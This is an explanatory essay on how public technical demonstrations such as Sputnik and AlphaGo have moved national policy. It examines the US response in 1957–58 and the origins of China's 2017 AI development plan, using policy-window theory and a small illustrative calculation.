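# AI Results as Sputnik Moments: How Demonstrations Have Moved National Governments

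## The 1957 satellite and how a demonstration can change policy

A Sputnik moment is a rival's public technical success that people take as proof that their own country is falling behind and use to call for government action. The name comes from Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched on 4 October 1957. Within a year the United States had created a military research agency, a civilian space agency and a large programme of federal aid to education. The launch has since been the standard example of a foreign success that prompts a government to act, and commentators now apply the comparison to artificial intelligence (AI).

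The economist Sebastien Laye gave the popular account of Sputnik in a 2025 opinion piece for The Hill, *No, DeepSeek isn't America's AI Sputnik moment*. He wrote that the satellite shattered an illusion of American supremacy, and that the education act, NASA and the Apollo programme followed. He doubted that a cheap and capable AI model from the Chinese company DeepSeek counted as a Sputnik moment, but he still drew the usual lesson from 1957 and asked for an "Apollo Program for AI". The phrase "Sputnik moment" implies that the rival's success produced the policy. That claim is about half right for 1957, and the error matters for anyone who wants to use the comparison.

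A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train or run models. Export controls are government limits on selling or giving access to listed technologies abroad. In AI they have mainly covered chips, but in 2026 they also covered models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. A demonstration is a public result that shows governments something they did not know was possible, near, cheap or dangerous. It can come from a country's own laboratories as well as from a rival's.

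### From the launch to the laws of 1958

Sputnik was a polished metal sphere, 22 inches across and weighing 184 pounds, with a radio transmitter whose signal was easy to pick up from the ground. As Steven Wagner recounts in *Eisenhower for Our Time* (2024), a history of Dwight Eisenhower's presidency, both superpowers had promised to launch satellites during the International Geophysical Year, a research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. The American public had assumed that its own country would go first. Most of the fear concerned the rocket, because people reasoned that if it could put a satellite into orbit, it could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States.

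The furor took several days to build, according to a NASA history of the period. Stuart Symington, a Democratic senator, called the launch more proof of communist superiority in missiles and blamed Eisenhower's thrift. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, began planning an investigation on the night of the launch. By January he was telling his party that the winners of the race for space would have total control over the earth. Eisenhower tried and failed to calm the furor on 9 October, when he told reporters that the Soviets had "put one small ball in the air" and that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". On 3 November the Soviet Union launched a second satellite, six times as heavy, with a dog on board. On 6 December the American answer, a rocket named Vanguard, exploded on the launch pad in front of the press. The first American satellite, Explorer, did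 not go up until the night of 31 January 1958, on an army rocket.

By then the government was already changing. In November Eisenhower had appointed James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as his science adviser. Early in 1958 the defence secretary put all military space work under a new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Eisenhower signed the law creating NASA, the civilian space agency, on 29 July, and the National Defense Education Act on 2 September. The education act paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. The defence budget also grew by about $2 billion. Wagner attributes the increase to Sputnik, an alarming official report and Democratic claims that the country had fallen behind in missiles.

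### What historians have found since

Historians disagree about how frightened Americans were. The older view, repeated by Amy Ryan and Gary Keeley in a 2017 article for the CIA, *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, is that the country panicked. Yanek Mieczkowski, whose work Wagner discusses, argues that most people did not. He says "elite voices" in politics and the news media created the crisis, and the defence industry and scientists joined in because they saw money in it. The polling favours Mieczkowski. In a survey from the days after the launch, with more data added after Explorer, 95 percent of Americans knew of Sputnik, 40 percent had dismissed it without serious thought, and 80 percent thought the United States was at least even or would soon catch up. Eisenhower's approval fell from 79 to 57 percent over 1957, but a fight over school desegregation in Little Rock and a weak economy also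 contributed. The dispute matters less for policy than it might seem, because senators and editors set the agenda whether or not the public shared their alarm.

The administration was much less surprised than the press. Ryan and Keeley write that officials knew a Soviet satellite would probably reach orbit by the end of 1957. The CIA's *Sputnik* (2017), a statement issued with 59 declassified documents, goes further, saying the launch stunned the public and press but not the policy and intelligence communities, though the agency has an interest in that account. Officials had not expected such a heavy satellite. Donald Quarles, the deputy defence secretary, told the National Security Council six days after the launch that Soviet rocketry was better than the United States had believed, and Eisenhower admitted to reporters that the satellite's weight had "astonished" scientists.

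They also knew that the United States could have gone first. Quarles told the president that the army's Redstone rocket could have orbited a satellite a year or more earlier. In September 1956 a rocket based on it reached 682 miles, after superiors had warned its designer, Wernher von Braun, not to put a satellite in the nose. The administration had chosen to keep its satellite separate from its missiles. Harford, in *Korolev's Triple Play*, an account of the Soviet programme, gives the more telling reason, which is that Eisenhower wanted other countries to accept satellites overhead before he sent up spy satellites, and a scientific one would raise fewer objections. Sputnik gave him that acceptance when no government protested at its crossing their borders, and Quarles remarked that the Russians had "done us a good turn".

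President Eisenhower had evidence about Soviet missiles that his critics lacked. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union from 70,000 feet since 1956. Eisenhower knew from the pictures that the Soviets were still in early testing, had made no preparations to deploy intercontinental missiles, and were at most a few months ahead. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, advised him to reveal that the United States could take such photographs. Eisenhower refused in order to protect the flights, so he had to argue for calm without citing his best evidence.

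The Soviet rocket was so large and powerful partly to make up for weaknesses elsewhere, but observers also took its power as a sign of a Soviet lead. Soviet engineers could not yet miniaturise their instruments or make light alloys, so they needed enormous thrust to lift anything. Their warheads were still too big for the nose cone, and their guidance was worse than the Americans'.

The Gaither committee, which Eisenhower had appointed in April 1957 to study fallout shelters, wrote the official report that added so much to the alarm. Its members went well beyond their brief, recommending that the planned first force of intercontinental missiles be raised from 80 to 600 and that the country spend an extra $3–5 billion a year on defence for five years. They also warned that by 1959 the American bomber force might be almost completely vulnerable to a Soviet missile attack. Within weeks someone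 leaked the report, and the Washington Post published a summary. The committee had compared American plans with what it assumed the Soviets had already built, and the historian David Snead points out that it never asked how likely a Soviet attack was.

This "missile gap" did not exist. An American estimate of 1959 projected that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 intercontinental missiles on launchers by the middle of 1961. In the *National Intelligence Estimate* of September 1961, which the State Department has since published, American analysts put the number of launchers at 10 to 25. The air force's intelligence chief dissented, but he estimated only about 50. The analysts thought that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build few of their cumbersome first-generation missiles and wait for a better one, while their propaganda suggested a large force. Censors have blacked out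 much of the evidence behind the revision, but it is a fair guess that it included satellite photographs. The National Security Archive notes that Corona, the first successful American photographic satellite, began operating in August 1960 and that such satellites located Soviet launch complexes.

The education act was the least new part of the 1958 programme. A US Senate history reproduced on the website STS Infrastructures records that the Senate had passed federal education bills in each of the last three Congresses, but the House had killed them. Marion Folsom, the cabinet secretary responsible, recalled that he and Eisenhower had turned towards mathematics and science teaching before the launch because they saw no chance of passing a bill to build classrooms. *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration* makes the same point about the wider effort, and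 Urban, in *More than science and Sputnik*, places the act among agendas that politicians had held for years. The language of racing also predated the launch. Bryn Mawr College's online exhibition *Education in Crisis* includes a November 1956 article from Parents' Magazine on "The Coming International Brains Race".

Missile development was well under way too. Government spending on missiles had risen from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957, before anyone could react to Sputnik.

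NASA is the best evidence for the popular story that Sputnik changed American policy. The agency was built around an aeronautics committee from 1915, but the White House had no plan to turn that committee into a space agency, and as late as February 1958 Eisenhower wanted to leave space to the Defense Department. "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!" he told Republican leaders. Killian, whose post Eisenhower had created in response to Sputnik, persuaded him otherwise. In a doctoral thesis, Shanahan (2014) argues that Eisenhower's space policy continued an existing strategy and was not a reaction to the satellite at all. That seems right for the reconnaissance satellites, which the air force was already developing, but less plausible for NASA.

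### How a result becomes a policy

Several steps separate a satellite in orbit from a signed education bill, and a result can fail to change policy at any of them.

Someone has to show the result, not just announce it. In late August 1957 the Soviet news agency TASS reported a successful test of an intercontinental missile able to reach any region of the globe. Siddiqi's *Korolev, Sputnik, and The International Geophysical Year* notes that the American press and public mostly ignored the report, and that those who noticed it dismissed it. Thirty-eight days later a modified version of the same rocket launched Sputnik. The two events had nearly the same military significance, but anyone with a suitable radio could check the second one.

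Then someone has to say what the result means. The satellite did not by itself settle whether the Soviet Union led in missiles. Symington, one of Eisenhower's domestic opponents, said it proved that the Soviets did, while Eisenhower's first statement called it a matter of scientific interest. Detlev Bronk, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, told Eisenhower privately that nothing in the achievement called for a change in the American programme. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, supported the alarming interpretation for his own reasons, telling the New York Times that the United States would have launched its own satellite if it had possessed a missile like the Soviet one.

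If the alarming interpretation prevails, a policy window may open, a short period in which an event makes leaders willing to adopt proposals that already exist. The idea comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* described policymaking as three separate streams. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises the problem stream as the conditions officials have come to see as needing action, the policy stream as the proposals experts and analysts have worked out, and the politics stream as elections, lobbying and the public mood. Most of the time the streams run independently, so a good proposal can go years without being linked to a problem. A window opens when all three briefly meet. People Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs work to attach their favoured solutions to whatever problem has just become urgent.

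Kingdon used the term "focusing event" for a crisis, disaster or symbol that pushes a problem up the policy agenda. Thomas Birkland (2018) argues that this notion is too broad. He also found that such events do not automatically open policy windows. In Signé's account of his findings, the effect depends on whether the public already cares about the field, whether the causes and harms are clear, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. Sputnik met all three conditions. There was already talk of a "brains race", people could easily picture the harm a warhead would do, and scientists, educators and the armed services all had requests ready. Most of this was equally true in August, when the missile announcement drew little reaction, so Birkland's conditions can't be the whole explanation.

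DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, report a common complaint that scholars who apply Kingdon's framework use the same terms but define them differently. An analyst could therefore find a "window" behind any law after it has passed. Later writers have also distinguished between getting a proposal onto the agenda and getting it adopted, which helps explain the events of 1957. The Gaither committee's plan received ample attention but less money than the low end of the range the committee had requested.

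When a policy window opens, the proposal that advances is often whichever one is ready. Stewart McClure, the chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, was a clear example of what Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur. On the day of the launch, he sent his chairman, Lister Hill, a memo reminding him of the bills that had died in the House. He also suggested, according to the Senate Historical Office's introduction to his oral history, *Stewart E. McClure*, that a bill already under consideration might do better if Congress treated it as a defence measure. The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center says that Hill and his co-author in the House, Carl Elliott, then renamed their bill the National Defense Education Act.

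A policy window can open the way for proposals to cooperate as well as proposals to race. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several of them look at the years just after the atomic bomb, when great powers seriously discussed handing the technology to an international body. The shock of the bomb had made this plan thinkable, much as Sputnik later did for federal school funding. The plan failed, partly because of the emerging Cold War, worries about sovereignty and too much secrecy.

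Finally, the rival that staged the demonstration reacts, often to the response abroad. Khrushchev took the news of Sputnik by telephone, congratulated the engineers and, he said, "calmly went to bed". The Communist Party newspaper Pravda gave it a few dry paragraphs. A day later, when the foreign response had become clear, the paper devoted nearly all of its front page to the satellite. Soviet leaders learned how much Sputnik mattered from the astonishment of other countries, especially the United States. Harford describes the second Sputnik as a rush job done at Khrushchev's behest.

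Siddiqi traces the Soviet timetable back to July 1955, when the White House announced that the United States would launch satellites during the Geophysical Year. The announcement gave Sergei Korolev, the chief Soviet rocket designer, a rival and a date to beat, after he had spent years lobbying a lukewarm government. In 1956 he heard about the US Army's September rocket test and wrongly believed that it was a failed attempt to launch a satellite. Partly for that reason, he put off the planned scientific laboratory, which weighed more than a ton, and built a simple sphere that he could launch sooner. Korolev was racing the Americans, although Eisenhower kept insisting that his satellite programme had never been a race.

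### Four kinds of news

A government can conclude from a result that something is possible, cheaper than anyone thought, or dangerous, or that a rival is ahead. One result may support several of these conclusions, and much of the argument after a demonstration is about which ones it supports.

Sputnik showed that the Soviet Union was ahead, though by less than most people thought, and that the rocket that launched it was a danger. Specialists learned little from it about what was possible, since the Russian theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky had worked out the mathematics of orbit in 1903, and it showed nothing about cost. AI results have differed in what they revealed. AlphaGo, the program that beat a champion at the board game Go in 2016, mostly showed what was possible, while DeepSeek's model provided new information about both cost and a rival.

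The distinction matters because each kind of news favours a different policy. A government that learns something is possible has reason to fund research. One that learns its rival is ahead will hear calls for a crash programme. If the thing turns out to be cheap, rivals can achieve it with less equipment, so denying them equipment is less effective. News of danger may be a reason for restrictions at home or an agreement with the rival. People who want a particular policy therefore have a motive to present a result as the kind of news that supports it. In 1957 a heavy satellite was good evidence about rocket thrust, but Symington presented it as evidence about the balance of missile forces, for which it was much weaker.

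Some writers reserve the label for real defeats. *What Would a 'Sputnik Moment' for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, a 2025 commentary by Huw Roberts for the British defence institute RUSI, defines a genuine Sputnik moment as one in which a rival surpasses American capabilities. In his view, DeepSeek's models did not meet that standard. The standard is sensible, but Sputnik itself only just meets it. The Soviets reached orbit first, but their lead in missiles was a few months at most, and the United States had held back a rocket that could have reached orbit before them. The looser definition works better for tracing policy, because governments act on what they believe a result proves.

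### A worked example with invented numbers

A small calculation shows where a demonstration enters a government's decision. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that a government will fund a crash programme if

q × r × L > C

where q is the chance that the rival gets some capability, L is the loss if it does, r is the share of that loss that the programme would avert, and C is what the programme costs. The left side is the loss that the government can expect to avoid by acting.

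Let L be 200 and C be 20, in the same units of money, and let r be 0.5. The programme is worth funding when q is above 20 ÷ (0.5 × 200), which is 0.2. Officials start out believing that q is 0.1. The expected benefit is then 0.1 × 0.5 × 200 = 10, half the cost, so they turn the programme down. The rival then shows a striking result, and the officials raise their estimate of q to 0.3. The expected benefit becomes 30, so they fund the programme. They fund the same programme, with the same stakes, because they have revised their view of what the rival can do.

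Race framing describes the development of a technology as a contest between states that one of them will win. It mostly affects L, the loss from a rival's success. If there can be only one winner, coming second means losing everything, so that loss looks far larger than it would in a market with room for several suppliers. With q back at 0.1 and no new result, the same programme passes once officials believe that L is above 400. At L = 450, the expected benefit is 22.5.

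A result and race talk can also combine when neither would be enough alone. Suppose a modest result lifts q to 0.15 and some race talk lifts L to 300. Each change alone gives a benefit of 15, which is too little, but together they give 22.5, which is enough. The decision then needs both, so it makes no sense to ask which one caused it. Whether race talk actually moves governments this way has to be settled by evidence, not arithmetic.

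The division of labour is imperfect, since news of danger raises L directly, and news that something is cheap can lower C as well as raise q. But it helps explain the quarrel of 1957. Eisenhower and the Gaither committee both thought a Soviet missile attack would be a catastrophe. They differed mainly over how soon the Soviets could launch one and how likely they were to do it, and Eisenhower had the photographs as evidence. In these terms, belief in the missile gap was a mistake about q. A government that believes q is 0.3 when it is 0.1 spends 20 for a benefit worth 10.

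Sometimes a demonstration changes only when a government acts. Without one, the officials' estimate might have risen from 0.1 by 0.05 a year as ordinary intelligence came in. It would then have reached the threshold after two years, and the government would have funded the programme soon after. In that case, the demonstration should get credit only for bringing the programme forward by about two years. The education act may be such a case, though a bill that had failed in three Congresses could have failed in a fourth.

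The formula's worst omission may be the rival's response. In state-backed racing, a government speeds up its own development, or accepts more risk in it, to catch or stay ahead of a rival state. The rival can see this and may speed up too. That raises q again, this time because of the programme, and officials may take the rise as proof that they were right to start. The formula also leaves out accidents in the government's own hurried programme, which belong in C but rarely appear in budgets.

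### Four tests of causation

Not every policy that follows a demonstration results from it. Four tests help identify the policies that do, and the 1957 case shows how each test can go wrong.

One way to judge a demonstration's effect on policy is to check what was already planned. If a bill, budget or draft strategy predates the result, the result cannot have supplied its content, though it may still have decided whether and when the measure passed. This test separates the education act, which had a long history, from NASA, which had very little. The test can mislead when few plans are adopted. Governments keep many proposals on file, so finding one does not show that it was about to become law.

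A law or speech that names the result, or the fear it raised, is evidence of a link between the result and the policy. The text and description in Teaching Legal History's *National Defense Education Act of 1958* present the act as meeting "critical national needs" and strengthening national defence, and Eisenhower spoke of national security when he signed it. But McClure had recommended the defence label because he thought it would win support. Such documents are good evidence of which arguments worked in Congress, but weaker evidence of why the sponsors wanted the bill. Hill had wanted federal aid to education long before he could use the satellite to justify it.

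If governments with no reason to feel beaten adopted similar measures at about the same time, a common cause is a more likely explanation than the result itself. Sputnik passed over every country, so 1957 offers no clean comparison with unaffected ones. The nearest substitute is the Soviet missile announcement that August, which gave the United States much the same information but prompted almost no reaction. AI cases suit this test better because many countries have written AI strategies, and only some of them saw themselves as losing to a rival.

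Renaming an old programme costs a government nothing, so new spending is a sign that its priorities have changed. Sputnik does well on this test. Natural History's *Fellow Traveler* reports that the budget of the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research, tripled right after the launch. WVIA (2007), an American public broadcaster, reports that the education act contributed more than a billion dollars to the new science curriculum. The $2 billion for defence is harder to judge. Missile spending had already been climbing steeply for four years, and Eisenhower agreed to the increase although he thought the country didn't need it.

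## AlphaGo and China's 2017 AI plan

DeepMind, a British company that Google bought in 2014, built AlphaGo to play the board game Go. In March 2016 the program beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean master, four games to one. In May 2017 it won all three games against Ke Jie, a 19-year-old from China who was then the world's top-ranked player. Less than two months later, on 20 July, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

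Commentators have since called AlphaGo China's Sputnik moment. The dates fit, and people who advised the Chinese government have said the matches mattered. But officials and scientists were preparing the 2017 plan well before Ke Jie lost, and some of its contents predate Lee Sedol's defeat.

### Two matches and their audiences

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround the other's stones. The rules are simple, but there are more possible positions than atoms in the known universe, so no computer can win by checking them all. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, relied mostly on fast search and used rules of thumb supplied by strong chess players. AlphaGo's designers combined search with learning. They trained one neural network (a program that learns from examples) to suggest promising moves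 and another to estimate who would win from a given position, so that the search could focus on sequences of moves worth following. The program then improved by playing against itself. Quartz reported that as late as 2014, people had expected play at AlphaGo's level to be another decade away.

People in China have played Go for more than 2,500 years. Kai-Fu Lee, an AI researcher who became a venture capitalist in Beijing, writes in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers* that scholars in ancient China had to master the game as one of four art forms. He says that more than 280 million people in China watched the Lee Sedol match, while most Americans barely noticed it. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, says that many of China's leading computer scientists went to see the games in person. *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), an Oxford study of Chinese AI policy, reports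 that searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, China's main search engine, reached their 2016 peak just after AlphaGo's victory.

Far fewer people in China could watch Ke Jie lose. The authorities blocked live video of the match at the last minute, according to AI Business' *Beijing Plans for AI to Be Made in China by 2030* (2017), a reprint of a New York Times report. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) called this Beijing's usual way of dealing with a champion's humiliation, and Ding also suspects that officials were protecting national pride. The censors may instead have wanted to deny Google good publicity, since China already blocked the company's services. Either way, the blackout doesn't fit well with the comparison to 1957, when Symington and Johnson wanted American voters to look at the satellite. Chinese officials who saw AlphaGo as a reason to spend money had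 no electorate to alarm and had to make their case inside the government.

### What the State Council published

The State Council completed the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July 2017 and released it twelve days later. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) made the text available in English. The plan sets out three stages, each with a target for the size of the AI industry.

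| By | Position in the world | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

A trillion yuan was then worth about $150 billion. Ding says the figures are for gross output, which counts sales to other industries as well as to final users, so it is larger than an industry's contribution to GDP. "Core" AI roughly means technology that any industry could use, such as chips or computer vision, and "related" industries make products like smart cars and robots, though Ding warns that the boundary between the two is unclear.

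The 2020 target required by far the fastest growth. Ding cites a market research estimate that China's AI industry would produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017. To reach 150 billion by 2020, it would have to more than double every year. After that, growth of 20 to 22 percent a year would meet the 2025 and 2030 targets. These figures assume that officials and the market researchers counted the industry in the same way, which they may not have. In DigiChina's later retrospective, *AI Policy and China*, the translators suggested that even the plan's drafters might admit their targets were "educated guesses".

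The drafters organised research under the formula "1 + N". The "1" was a new AI megaproject, which in Chinese science policy means a large state research effort with grants and other support attached. The "N" stood for national research programmes that already existed and would now do more AI work. Around this the drafters put a long list of other measures:

- tax relief for small AI companies and start-ups
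- industrial parks, and access to public data
- AI degrees at universities, and programming lessons in schools
- recruitment of foreign-based scientists through existing talent schemes
- exchange of technology between civilian and military laboratories
- AI in hospitals, courts, city management and policing
- laws, ethical norms and a system for assessing AI safety

China's 2017 AI plan gave no figure for public spending. It called for officials to make full use of the money and laboratories they already had, and for the market to supply much of the investment.

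Despite its ambitious targets, the plan acknowledged that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, that its research institutes and companies had little international influence, and that it had far fewer top AI researchers than it needed. The plan also claimed that China ranked second in the world for AI papers and patents and led in speech and image recognition.

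The plan does convey a sense that China is falling behind, but it doesn't mention AlphaGo. It says China must act because "the world's major developed countries" have made AI a national strategy and are issuing plans for it. The stated worry was about other governments, not a company's game-playing program.

### The Sputnik claim

The best evidence for AlphaGo's influence appeared the day the plan came out. Two professors who had consulted with the government on AI told the New York Times that Lee Sedol's defeat had "a profound impact on politicians in China". They described the defeat as a sort of Sputnik moment that opened the way for new funding.

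The two AI academics, whom the paper did not name, were in a position to know, and their accounts agreed. But they were speaking more than a year after the match, and they stood to gain from the money they were talking about. Their accounts are still valuable because few other people who dealt with Chinese officials on the subject have described the officials' reaction.

Later accounts mostly repeat this one interview, so they add little corroboration. Quartz summarised it cautiously, writing that the defeats "played a role". The Verge's *China and the US are battling to become the world's first AI* (2017) said that the games galvanised Chinese politicians and that the two professors helped to shape the plan itself. The Times had said only that the professors consulted with the government about a related investment programme. A later essay from Harvard's Belfer Center, *Is China Beating the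 U.S. to AI Supremacy?*, begins the story with President Xi Jinping's personal reaction to the match, citing Kai-Fu Lee's book. It also dates Lee Sedol's defeat to 2016 in one passage and 2017 in another, so its chronology may be unreliable.

Kai-Fu Lee's account of the matches is mainly about the technology industry. From his office in Zhongguancun, Beijing's technology district, he saw investors, entrepreneurs and officials catch what he calls an AI fever after the Seoul games, though he concedes that the buzz "didn't quite rival" the American reaction to Sputnik. His description of Chinese start-ups is first-hand and believable, but he ran a fund that invested in them and had reason to like the story. He has less to offer on the government, where his argument is that the plan came less than two months after Ke Jie's last game.

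The gap of only six weeks between the last game and the date on the plan counts against his claim. That is too little time to draft a document covering subjects from quantum computing to pensions and get it through the Chinese bureaucracy. If AlphaGo influenced the plan, it must have done so mostly through the first match.

Evidence from the spring of 2016 is more useful, since nobody then knew that a national plan would follow. In April, Ding reports, thinkers from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission took part in a workshop on what the Lee Sedol match meant for military command. Some Chinese strategists therefore took a board game seriously enough to hold a meeting about it within weeks. (They were already investing in military AI, after the Pentagon announced a new technology strategy in 2014.)

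At about the same time, Deng Zhidong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, cited AlphaGo in calling for a national AI programme. He opened *关于发展我国人工智能技术与产业的建议* (2016), a set of proposals for developing Chinese AI, with the score of the match. He wanted China to have its own versions of DARPA, the American military research agency created after Sputnik, and the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. He invoked the determination with which China had built its atomic bomb, missiles and first satellite. He thought China was not a generation behind in AI and had a short window in which to overtake.

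This closely matches what Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs do, and Deng wasn't the first to ask. He notes that the heads of Baidu and of iFlytek, a speech recognition company, had used that year's Two Sessions, the annual meetings of China's legislature and its main political advisory body, to urge the government to make AI a national strategy. Those meetings opened a few days before AlphaGo's first game and continued during the match. It's hard to tell whether AlphaGo prompted the two executives to speak or just gave them a good opportunity.

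### Programmes that already existed

China had AI policies before its 2017 AI plan. In a 2015 guideline on "Internet Plus", a policy for spreading internet technology through the economy, the State Council told officials to speed up breakthroughs in core AI technology, as Deng points out. In May 2016 four agencies issued a three-year AI programme, *“互联网+”人工智能三年行动实施方案*. This was two months after the Seoul match, so AlphaGo could have affected the programme's wording or timing, but the programme's legal basis was the 2015 guideline.

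The programme aimed for China's AI technology and industry as a whole to be in step with the rest of the world by 2018, with some Chinese companies as global leaders and a market for AI applications on the order of 100 billion yuan. The State Council's own plan, supposedly an emergency response to AlphaGo, set similar goals for 2020, two years later than the four agencies behind the programme had already promised.

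Ding argues that the State Council plan gathered existing work and gave it national status. Besides the three-year programme, he lists a robotics plan from April 2016 and a five-year plan for emerging industries that placed AI sixth among 69 tasks. The methods were older still. A 2006 science plan had launched sixteen megaprojects, with funding estimated at 500 billion yuan. In the 1980s the government had promoted biotechnology through a similar sequence of a modest programme, a coordinating body, a State Council policy document and then large-scale funding. Cities were already acting too, with Tianjin announcing a $5 billion AI fund in June 2017, a month before the plan came out. Laskai observed at the time, in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, that officials around the country already knew that AI was a priority.

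Rogier Creemers, a specialist in Chinese technology policy and one of the plan's translators, went further in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), an essay written with the other translators. He wrote that the plan was "not a moonshot". The Apollo programme had a single goal that anyone could check, while the Chinese plan reads like a wish list, with some items included only to satisfy rival departments. Creemers traces this to a habit of central planning. Party leaders identify the main tension of the period, which in 2017 was between people's material needs and the country's lagging productivity, then break it into smaller problems and look for ways to solve each one. They have favoured science and technology as solutions since Deng Xiaoping's time. On this account, AI was attractive because it might cut the cost of health care in an ageing country or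 make officials easier to supervise, and the leadership would have wanted it regardless of who was winning at Go.

This accounts well for the plan's contents but doesn't settle why it appeared when it did. The American education act of 1958 also consisted of old requests, and Sputnik still helped it pass Congress. Creemers warns against dismissing the Chinese plan as mere paperwork, because officials used political capital on it.

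### Pan Yunhe and "AI 2.0"

The study from which much of the plan came is a better guide to timing. Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advises the government, argued that AI was entering a new stage, "AI 2.0". He meant AI built around big data, online crowds, combinations of text, sound and images, human-machine cooperation, and autonomous vehicles and equipment. The academy developed the idea into a proposal for a national programme.

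*Dean Feng was elected as the expert of the compilation group* (2016), a short Fudan University news item, is the most informative document on the drafting. On 1 September 2016 the academy held the founding meeting of an expert committee for the AI 2.0 project. By then China's leadership had approved the idea, and the Ministry of Science and Technology had commissioned the academy to write a medium- and long-term strategy for leading in AI by 2030. The committee intended to cover big data, crowd intelligence, cross-media perception, hybrid intelligence and unmanned systems, and all five reappear as research priorities in the State Council's plan. The plan's 2030 target and much of its research agenda were therefore in place nearly nine months before Ke Jie played AlphaGo.

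It is unclear whether Pan's study began before or after AlphaGo's Seoul match in March 2016. Synced's *Nature Paper Puts An Eye on China's New Generation of AI* (2020) reports that a 2020 journal article, several of whose authors had taken part in the plan, gave the plan's dates as 2015–2030. If the work started in 2015, the study came before the match. But 2015 could just as well be the baseline for measuring progress, so the date is weak evidence. The leadership approved the study before September 2016, but these documents don't show whether it did so before or after the match.

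*Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016) is partial evidence of what motivated Pan. It mentions AlphaGo early on as a breakthrough that drew worldwide attention, and again as an example of turning big data into knowledge. It gives much more weight to the spread of sensors and the internet, the growth of data, and demand from cities, hospitals and factories. It also lists earlier research by Pan's academy on intelligent cities, big data and manufacturing. If Pan's project had begun as a reaction to AlphaGo, he would probably have given the program more prominence, since it was the most famous AI result in the world at the time.

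In July 2016, four months after Lee Sedol's defeat, the government announced fifteen megaprojects to run until 2030, in fields including quantum communication, cybersecurity and brain science, but not AI. Officials added AI 2.0 as the sixteenth in February 2017, according to Ding, who takes this as a sign of how recently AI had risen to that level. If Chinese leaders were stunned in March, they still left AI off the most obvious list that summer, perhaps because the list was too far along to change. AI's standing rose between July and February, and the most likely immediate cause is the approved proposal from Pan's academy.

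The science ministry had its own reasons for wanting a national plan. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, in the same essay as Creemers, describe the plan as "clearly driven by" a ministry whose influence was waning. The three-year programme of 2016 had divided responsibility for AI among four agencies. The 2017 plan placed the office that would carry it out in the science ministry and, Ding notes, didn't mention the other three agencies. Laskai also reads the plan as the ministry's attempt to take back control of high technology from other departments and the academies.

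The ministry behind the office didn't get everything it wanted. When the office opened in November 2017, it included representatives from 15 ministries and commissions, according to Ben Murphy's profile of the plan's 27-member advisory committee, which Pan headed. A month later, the industry ministry published its own AI action plan. The ministry behind the office would have had the same motive without AlphaGo, but AlphaGo would have given it a convenient argument that it had good reason to use.

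### Governments that had not lost at Go

South Korea's government reacted fastest. Within days of Lee Sedol's last game, it announced that it would spend about a trillion won, or roughly $860 million, on AI over five years, and President Park Geun-hye spoke openly of an "AlphaGo shock". Officials probably had at least parts of the programme ready, since one that size takes more than a few days to design, but the match explains why they announced it that week. This makes South Korea the clearest case of a government responding to AlphaGo. China's plan came sixteen months after the match and did not specify a sum or mention AlphaGo.

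The United States and Canada also produced national AI strategies in this period, though neither had seen a national champion lose to AlphaGo. The Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI in October 2016, and Canada followed with a strategy in March 2017. In a book that Ding translated, researchers from the Chinese company Tencent and a government institute wrote that China had "followed the United States and Canada in releasing a national AI strategy".

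These governments also had a more general reason to act, because machine learning had started to work. According to Deng's proposals, the best systems' error rate on a standard test of recognising a thousand kinds of object fell from 15.3 percent in 2012 to 3.08 percent in February 2016, compared with 5.1 percent for people. Companies were spending heavily on the same methods. An official in Ottawa or Beijing could have concluded from this that AI deserved a strategy, even without AlphaGo.

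American and Canadian officials had also heard of AlphaGo, and it may have helped persuade them that AI was advancing quickly. They had no reason to feel beaten, though. Their strategies suggest that a country didn't need to be humiliated to act, but they don't show what governments would have done if AlphaGo had never existed.

The American reports may also have influenced the Chinese plan directly. Ding mentions analysts who found similarities between the reports and the plan, and Baidu searches for AI jumped again when the first report appeared. The Chinese drafters' complaint about the strategies of developed countries is also consistent with this influence. Still, the reports came out a month after the expert committee's founding meeting, so they could have shaped the plan's drafting but not the decision to commission it.

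### Decision, date, rank or publicity

AlphaGo was probably not the reason the Chinese government wanted an AI policy. It had one in 2015, and by 2017 governments of countries whose players had not lost to AlphaGo wanted one too. The matches also contributed little to the plan's content. The plan's targets extended those of an earlier programme, its megaproject followed a model from 2006, and its research agenda came from Pan's academy.

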